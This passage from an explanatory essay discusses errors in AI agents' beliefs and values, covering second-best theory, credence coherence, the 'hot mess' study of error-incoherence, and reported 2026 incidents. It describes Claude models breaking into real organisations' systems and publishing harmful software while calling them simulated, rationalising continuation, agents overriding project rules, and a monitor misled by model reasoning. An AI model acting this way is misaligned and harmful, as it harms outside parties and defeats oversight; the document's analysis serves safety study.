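But U must depend in some way on what the agent does, or the agent would have no reason to prefer one action to another. The imagined people therefore have to work out what the agent does and respond to it. A sophisticated agent might realise this and choose its actions to influence them, even though it can't send them any signal. For instance, it might try to get them to define U in a way that is easy to maximise.

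One commenter describes the proposal as a trade. The agent cares only about U, and the imagined people care about our world, so they reward the agent with a high U if it treats our world well. The agent could use the same link to drive a hard bargain. Another commenter suggests that the initial reflection should ignore the agent entirely. Christiano agrees, but expects people to let the agent's behaviour affect U once they understand the risks, because that is how they control it. The proposal therefore needs people who can reason about a powerful agent without being manipulated by it, and designers would have to trust them to decide when they were ready.

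### Are mistaken beliefs safer than mistaken values?

Some people who discuss these designs argue that the inevitable errors in an agent's beliefs and planning are less dangerous than errors in its values. Bad beliefs and plans make an agent less effective, but they don't normally direct it towards a particular wrong goal. An agent with good values also has a reason to correct its beliefs, while one with bad values has no reason to correct its values.

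The argument is plausible for mistakes that experience can expose, but weaker for lasting or irreversible ones. In the theorems about self-modifying agents, a small error in an agent's probabilities could do far more harm than an equally small error in its utilities. This comparison is rough because the two errors have different units, but it gives no general reason to worry less about mistaken beliefs.

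*Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* points out that an agent's beliefs and values can be mixed until it is no longer clear which is which. For the reactor controller, for example, ignoring meltdowns had the same effect as not caring about them. For an agent told to maximise U, a belief about U takes the place of a value. The hospital agent has the right ultimate goal, but its false belief makes it as indifferent to hidden suffering in practice as an agent with bad values.

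### When getting closer to the ideal makes things worse

The optimistic case also assumes that an agent does better as it comes closer to the ideal. The *theory of second best* in economics gives reason to doubt that this holds in general. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when one condition for an ideal outcome can't be met, meeting all the others is usually not the best option.

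A polluting factory illustrates the problem. At a price of P, it sells 10 − P units. Each unit costs 2 to make and causes 4 of damage. An ideal market has competition and a pollution tax equal to the damage. The table gives the total value to society, which is what the goods are worth to buyers minus production costs and the damage.

| | No pollution tax | Tax of 4 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 4 units, value 8 | 2 units, value 6 |
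| Competition | 8 units, value 0 | 4 units, value 8 |

The monopolist restricts output to raise its price, which happens to offset the missing pollution tax exactly. Correcting either fault alone makes society worse off. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, which is critical of how policy analysts use the theory, notes that under it, adding a fault can even be an improvement. In the example, a government that couldn't tax pollution would do well to permit a monopoly.

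A limited agent's faults can offset one another in the same way. If the overconfident hospital agent also had an irrational habit of refusing unfamiliar drugs, it would use the standard drug and do no harm. Removing only the habit would lower its average value from 0 to −9.01. Similarly, in planning by inference, an agent that computed the exact posterior took reckless gambles that an agent using a cruder approximation avoided.

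The theorem is narrower than its reputation suggests, however. Schwarz explains in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that it concerns the rates at which desirable features trade off against each other. If the ideal rate between two features is unattainable, the best attainable state generally departs from the ideal rates between the others too. The exception is when both the value of the features and the limits on achieving them are *separable*, meaning roughly that each feature's contribution doesn't depend on the rest. In *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, Wiens (2020) extends the result from economic policy to abstract moral principles, but argues that its implications are more specific than people usually think.

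Schwarz suggests that coming closer to the ideal does help if we measure closeness by the right features. If the features are good in themselves, their values add up, and more of each is always better, then the best attainable state is plausibly also the closest to the ideal. With other features, it may not be. For example, the ideal value of a quantity might be 7, but if only values below 6 are possible, the best of those could be 2. Counting an agent's faults is therefore a poor way to measure how far it is from the ideal.

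### Becoming more coherent

The philosophers Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona have shown that there is a reliable way to benefit from moving beliefs towards an ideal. Ideal *credences*, or degrees of belief, are *coherent*, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Someone with incoherent credences is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each seem fair to them but together lose money whatever happens.

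Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, discusses Joshua, who gives a coin a 20% chance of landing heads and a 20% chance of landing tails. Joshua would sell a $1 bet on each side for 20 cents. He would collect 40 cents and pay out $1, losing 60 cents for certain, or 30 cents per dollar staked.

The nearest coherent credences are 50% for each side. The table shows what happens as Joshua moves towards them. Inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between his credences and the truth, which is 1 for the side that came up and 0 for the other. This sum is the same whichever way the coin lands. The last column is for a separate choice, explained below.

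| Credence in each side | Certain loss per $1 staked | Inaccuracy | Average payoff from the choice below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.30 | 0.68 | 4.6 |
| 30% | $0.20 | 0.58 | 4.6 |
| 40% | $0.10 | 0.52 | 3.8 |
| 50% | $0 | 0.50 | 3.8 |

De Bona and Staffel proved that, for a wide class of accuracy measures, moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences always increases accuracy. They also showed that an agent can reduce the certain loss at the same time. An agent can therefore benefit from becoming more coherent even if it never becomes fully coherent. In *Updating Incoherent Credences* (2021), they ask how such an agent should respond to new evidence, since the usual rule is defined only for coherent credences.

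But these guarantees don't ensure better decisions. Suppose Joshua knows that the coin lands heads only 20% of the time. He must choose between F, which pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and G, which loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. G pays more on average, 4.6 to F's 3.8. He chooses G if he relies on his original credence in heads, but switches to F once that credence passes one third on its way to 50%. He would do better to keep his credence in heads and raise his credence in tails to 80%. Those credences would also be coherent, and they would fit what he knows.

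Konek concludes that avoiding sure losses is a poor measure of how well beliefs guide action, since conspiracy theorists and excellent forecasters can both be perfectly coherent. Konek instead proposes directly measuring how well credences guide choices, and shows that if this measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some path towards coherence is guaranteed to improve credences on both measures.

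Coherence would not help the hospital agent either. A probability of zero that patients suffer is as coherent as a probability of 1%.

### What the agent pursues and what it can lose

An agent told to maximise U will in practice maximise its current estimate of U. If we know what the estimate leaves out, we can describe the objective the agent actually pursues. The overconfident hospital agent pursues what people want but ignores hidden suffering, so we can predict that it will accept other treatments that conceal pain. The cautious agent seems to prefer familiar options, but this preference should fade as it learns more. If an agent's estimate keeps changing for reasons unrelated to evidence, the agent has no stable objective.

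Whether a small error causes only a small loss depends on how we measure the error. If the agent's error about U′ is small for every action, its loss is also small, but nobody can compute U′ to check this. Designers can test how well the agent predicts observations, but an agent that predicts them perfectly can still cause the largest possible loss. Christiano's U ranges from 0 to 1, so the loss can't exceed 1, even though a loss of 1 is the difference between the best possible future and the worst.

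## Language models: inconsistent errors and a consistent one

An agent whose estimate of its goal keeps changing has no stable objective, and language models often answer the same question differently across attempts. If most of their mistakes are inconsistent in this way, advanced AI may fail more like a badly run factory than an agent with its own goal. One research group has measured how consistent the mistakes are and expects roughly this kind of failure. But in several incidents in 2026, models kept to a harmful course of action for hours.

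### The hot mess theory

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that the more intelligent something is, the less well a single goal explains its behaviour. Under this *hot mess theory*, a very capable AI is more likely to undermine itself than to pursue a wrong goal efficiently. The first evidence was a survey in which four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions, five others ranked the list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by coherence. Entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

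The question about coherence combined two different things: having one fixed goal and not working against oneself. A large company has many more goals than a thermostat but may pursue them all efficiently. The rankings may therefore show only that intelligent things have complicated goals.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the theory on language models. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the authors, and the research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They ask a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts. *Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Then

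error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

We can write each answer to a multiple-choice question as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The squared distance between two answers is 0 if they match and 2 if they don't. The table shows three models answering a question whose correct answer is A.

| Model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
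|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A 40% of the time; B, C and D 20% each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

In the second row, the average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Its squared distance from the correct answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48, and the rest of the error is variance.

Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model and vary the randomness in its answers and, for some tasks, the worked examples in its prompt. Their main results use a version based on the KL divergence:

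average error = KL(y‖f̄) + average of KL(f̄‖f)

Here y is the correct answer, f is the set of probabilities the model gives in one attempt, and f̄ is a geometric average of those probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. The version with squared distances gave similar results.

Critics object that error-incoherence, being a share of the error, doesn't measure the error's size. In the table, the best model has the highest error-incoherence. If a model always gives the same wrong answer when it errs, its error-incoherence by the squared measure equals its accuracy, so a model that is right 99.9% of the time scores 99.9%. Its rare mistake could still be entirely predictable in content and very harmful.

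The name of the measure also caused confusion. An earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called it "incoherence", which suggests muddled thinking or an inability to carry out plans. A model can have either problem and still make the same mistake every time. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The measure suits only tasks with a definite right answer. A good rock-paper-scissors player, for example, varies their moves on purpose, and that variation is not an error.

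### Longer reasoning and scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU). In SWE-bench, the models had to fix faults in real software, and automatic tests checked their fixes. Other questions concerned safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

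The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of worked examples with three attempts each. The Claude and OpenAI models could give a probability for each option instead of guessing. For SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which automated tests each attempt passed. A test that the model passed in half of its attempts adds 0.25 to the squared bias and 0.25 to the variance, before averaging over tests.

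The researchers then sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them, or by how many actions they took. In every setting, errors were less consistent on the questions with longer reasoning. For Qwen3, the pattern was almost identical across model sizes, although the larger models made fewer errors. For safety questions without fixed options, the researchers measured only how much the meaning of the answers varied, and this variation also generally rose with length. In one example, chosen because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched its answer to a question about disconnection in almost every attempt.

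Because models reason for longer about harder questions, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one.

This comparison holds the question fixed, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes the scatter. On some questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one answer while a long one can support several, whichever model is answering. Wavering between two answers may also make a model write more. In SWE-bench, any attempt that reached 250 messages or one hour counted as leaving the software unchanged, so an almost finished repair could count as a complete failure. This probably happened most on the longest tasks.

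Another experiment by Hägele and colleagues suggests that longer reasoning is not what causes error-incoherence. If it were, error-incoherence should have risen when they gave models a larger budget for reasoning, but it fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget gives a model more room to notice and correct its mistakes. They looked for signs of this by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, but found no clear pattern. Unusually long reasoning is therefore a useful warning that an answer may be unreliable, but cutting it short might not help.

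Averaging several answers reduces the scatter. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For the model in the second row of the table, averaging 32 answers would reduce the variance from 0.72 to about 0.02 and leave the squared bias at 0.48. A majority vote among those 32 answers would usually pick A. Voting would not help the model that always answers B. Voting is also hard to use when an agent acts in the world, because the agent often can't undo its first attempt and try again.

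### Does a larger model make more consistent mistakes?

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on the easiest questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate in all groups, but variance shrank much more slowly on hard questions.

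Critics complained that the paper overemphasized the hardest questions. In the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger in four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose only slightly in the fifth. Llama 3 showed no such rise. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", which fits the results better.

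Mistakes in the answer key may also account for some of the greater consistency on easy questions. The calculation assumes that the key is always right. If the key is wrong about a question, a strong model that gives the correct answer every time will look consistently wrong, and such cases make up more of its apparent errors as its real mistakes become rarer.

### Imitating an optimiser

The paper also asks whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal reliably. Hägele and colleagues studied this with a simple mathematical landscape shaped like a bowl:

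f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is a position described by four numbers, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A makes the bowl curve 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. An ordinary program took small downhill steps of equal length from 20,000 starting points. The researchers then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each step digit by digit. These transformers had 47,000 to 5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

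Each trained network then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, relying on its own predictions. Bias was the distance from b to the average finishing point, and variance was the scatter of the finishing points. Both were smaller in larger networks, but bias fell much faster with size. Small prediction errors compounded over the walk, and variance made up a growing share of the error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to follow it over many steps. If advanced AI developed in the same way, most of its remaining failures would not come from pursuing the wrong goal.

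The experiment gives only weak support for that conclusion, because "variance" here means scatter between starting points, not between attempts at the same task. The networks always chose the most probable digit, so a given starting point always led to the same finishing point. Suppose a network starts at +10 and at −10 and always stops after nine tenths of the way to 0. It finishes at +1 and −1, which average to 0, so the bias is zero and the error-incoherence is 100%, even though the network makes the same mistake of stopping too early every time.

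The networks were also trained on only one objective, so they had little opportunity to learn a different one. The bias of the smallest networks reflects a lack of skill more than a preference for some other point, so the experiment is a poor guide to whether a capable system might learn a wrong goal.

Hägele and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect scattered errors. A language model is a *dynamical system*, meaning that each word or action determines the state from which it produces the next. Only a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems optimise one fixed objective. But only a tiny fraction write grammatical English, and training reliably produces those. Since consistent optimisers are rare among possible systems, producing one takes work, and AI companies are doing that work because customers want agents that can finish long tasks.

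### When training succeeds at the wrong thing

Even if random errors dominated today, they might not in future. Hägele and colleagues split bias into two parts:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

The first part is the gap between the model's average behaviour and the objective its developers trained it on. The second, bias_spec, is the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. For example, if developers want a model to repair software but reward it for passing automatic tests, bias_spec is the difference between passing the tests and repairing the software properly.

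They believe that their tasks had no meaningful gap of the second kind. Where there is one, they worry that it would become the main source of error as models become more capable, because variance and bias_mesa would both shrink towards zero. The model would then consistently pursue what its training rewarded, as happens with over-optimised rewards. They therefore recommend more research on misspecified goals and on *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward in a way that its developers didn't intend.

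The two parts can offset each other, like the hospital agent's faults. If a weak model fixes the software only because it can't find a loophole in the tests, reducing bias_mesa would make its behaviour worse.

### Evidence from newer models

The models that Hägele and colleagues tested are more than a year old. Several studies from 2026 cover newer models, but they measure consistency in different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency in whether an agent succeeds, in the steps it takes, and in its costs.

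An agent's steps can vary without much effect on the result. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 records of six models working on 19 tasks. The models generally chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details of their requests. Only consistency in the choice and order of tools predicted success. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 software tasks. The Claude agent was the most consistent and the Llama agent the least, even though the Llama agent's runs were shorter. Longer runs don't always mean less consistency across models, but this study counted successful runs as well as failures.

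Both inconsistent and consistent errors can occur on the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen agent scored 0.80 on one attempt at a task and 0.10 on another. A Doubao agent scored 0.10 on all three attempts at the same task.

*MortarBench* (2026) looks more directly at repeated mistakes. It gave models two sets of mortgage documents for each question. A Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to answer wrongly on the second set after a wrong answer on the first as after a right one. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a Mistral model. The paper takes a ratio of 1 to mean random guessing and a high ratio to mean a consistent false belief. However, differences in difficulty between questions can alone produce a high ratio. If a model always got the same nine tenths of the questions right and had an even chance of getting each of the others right,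 the ratio would be 19, although its mistakes were random.

A model can also be inconsistent between attempts but persist in the same error within each one. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) examined 100 failed attempts by twelve models at tasks with partly unstated requirements. In 25% of them, the agent replaced a rule in the project's documents with one of its own and defended it over repeated submissions. In 21%, the agent's own check showed the violation, but the agent never fixed it. If such an agent picked a different wrong rule each time, repeated trials would record mostly variance, even though the agent firmly pursued the wrong thing within each attempt.

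Scattered errors can also have different causes. A model may lose track of information it received earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have the information and weigh it badly. Critics of the hot mess paper suggest experiments to separate these causes, such as repeating the relevant information just before the model decides. Anthropic later ran a similar experiment on a model that had attacked real systems.

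### Real systems that models called simulated

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the attacks mainly to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment.

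By September Anthropic had changed its mind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident and described two faults in the models. Their reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion allowed them to continue, and they pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic was judging its own products, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

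In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and fifteen outside computers installed it. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 almost always described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic then showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and hadn't considered the question for the rest.

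The model could therefore read the evidence correctly but did not do so in context. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share later fell to nearly zero, then rose to about 40% after the system replaced the model's long working record with a summary for the second time, so the accumulated record may have been sustaining the error.

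To test this, Anthropic restarted the model near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next move, 40% of the time when three of its moves came in between, and never without a reminder. Losing track of a limit thus seems to be part of the explanation, though here it led to persistence instead of scattered behaviour.

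### A false belief, a changed objective or both?

A model that attacks a real company may think the company is simulated, or give little weight to harming it. One way to find out which is to correct the belief and see whether the behaviour changes, as with the drivers who crossed ice. Anthropic edited the records of the first three incidents and let each model continue from there.

| Model | What Anthropic added | What the model then did |
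|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | Continued about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the target was on the public internet | Always abandoned its original route, but looked for a simulated one 22% of the time |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the target was an established business | Continued 67% of the time, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Continued 23% of the time, mostly only reading data |
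| Internal research model | An opening line in its own reasoning that the systems were real | Stopped every time, compared with 5.5% before |

Claude Opus 4.7's main false belief was that it had permission. When asked during the attack, it usually replied that the company was real and that it was authorised to access the company's systems. In replays, it questioned this authorisation in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had granted permission, the model always conceded that nobody had. One question was enough to bring out the information it needed, so this was also a failure to check.

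The internal research model did spend a long time testing whether the internet was real, but it wrongly concluded that it had found a complete replica. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped on its own. The July report treated this as an encouraging sign. In replays from the same point, however, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original run alone would have been misleading.

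Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain by a false belief alone. At one point, stronger signs that the target was real made it write that the target might be real about 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but its actions barely changed. Indifference to harm can't explain everything either, since a model that didn't care would also have carried on after the plain statement.

Whether Mythos 5 should continue the exercise depends on both its beliefs and its objective. Suppose finishing the exercise is worth 1 and attacking a real company does harm C. When asked at one point, Mythos 5 gave a 5% probability that its target was real. Continuing is then better than stopping only if 0.95 − 0.05C is above zero, so C must be below 19. No sensible developer would put the harm that low. When the questioner asked why it was proceeding despite a 5% chance of harm, the model lowered its estimate to between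 1% and 2% instead of stopping.

Here the plan seems to have shaped the belief, whereas an ideal agent would base its plan on what it believes. More generally, when Mythos 5 had admitted that real harm was possible and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. It also acknowledged harm more often when told that nobody would read the answer (27% compared with 13%). Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 represented the systems as real while describing them as simulated, but these tools can produce false readings.

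Both explanations are therefore partly right. Mythos 5 in effect tried to complete its exercise and gave weight to outsiders only when the harm to them was undeniable. Anthropic found no sign that it had any goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide evidence. The other models fit a milder version of this description, in which a false belief explains more of the behavior.

Even so, these models were willing to give up on the exercise. When Anthropic allowed the internal research model to abandon an impossible task without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of finding that its target had disappeared. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident had repeatedly tried to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work. Part of the problem may have been that the models had no acceptable way to fail.

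Anthropic did not find a single cause in training. Much of the training uses simulated environments, which may bias models towards concluding that they are in one. Anthropic had also removed some exercises that rewarded models for accepting that a task was impossible, partly because it suspected that the exercises made Mythos 5 lazy. It now considers this a mistake. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. This fits bias_spec, since the training had favoured persistence over knowing when to stop.

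### Rare conditions and large losses

The behaviour in the incidents reveals an objective that helps predict the next mistake, unlike the scattered errors in the hot mess experiments. An observer who expected a model to overstep its limits when its task was impossible would often have been right outside security work too. In simulated programming tasks that a model couldn't complete without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none.

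Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31%, and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are uncertain because the program that ran the tests was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and because the two newer models sometimes caused harm after correctly calling their surroundings simulated.

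If we treat the runs as repeated attempts at one task with only two outcomes, error-incoherence by the squared measure is one minus the rate of harm, which is 18% for Mythos 5 and 69% for Opus 5. Opus 5, the safer model, has less consistent errors, which makes voting more useful. Suppose eleven copies of a model vote independently on a single decision. At Opus 5's 31% rate of harm, the majority would choose the harmful option about 9% of the time. At Mythos 5's 82% rate, the majority would choose it 99% of the time.

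Bias and variance don't measure value loss, because they count a wrong answer in a quiz and an attack on a company as errors of the same size. Even one random error can be disastrous if it is irreversible. The incidents also show that average loss is not very informative. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe as these four, so the loss per run was tiny. Yet harmful behaviour was common when a model had an impossible task, an open connection and a reason to think that nothing was real. As with the Go program that misjudged large rings of stones, the loss depends mostly on how often such conditions arise and how much is at stake when they do.

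A second model that checks the first can make the same mistake. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it read the model's reasoning and concluded that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning from the monitor, the rate rose to about 50%. But the same system probably caught the internal research model only because that model described the harm in its reasoning, so hiding the reasoning from monitors would fix the first error but probably make them miss cases like this one.
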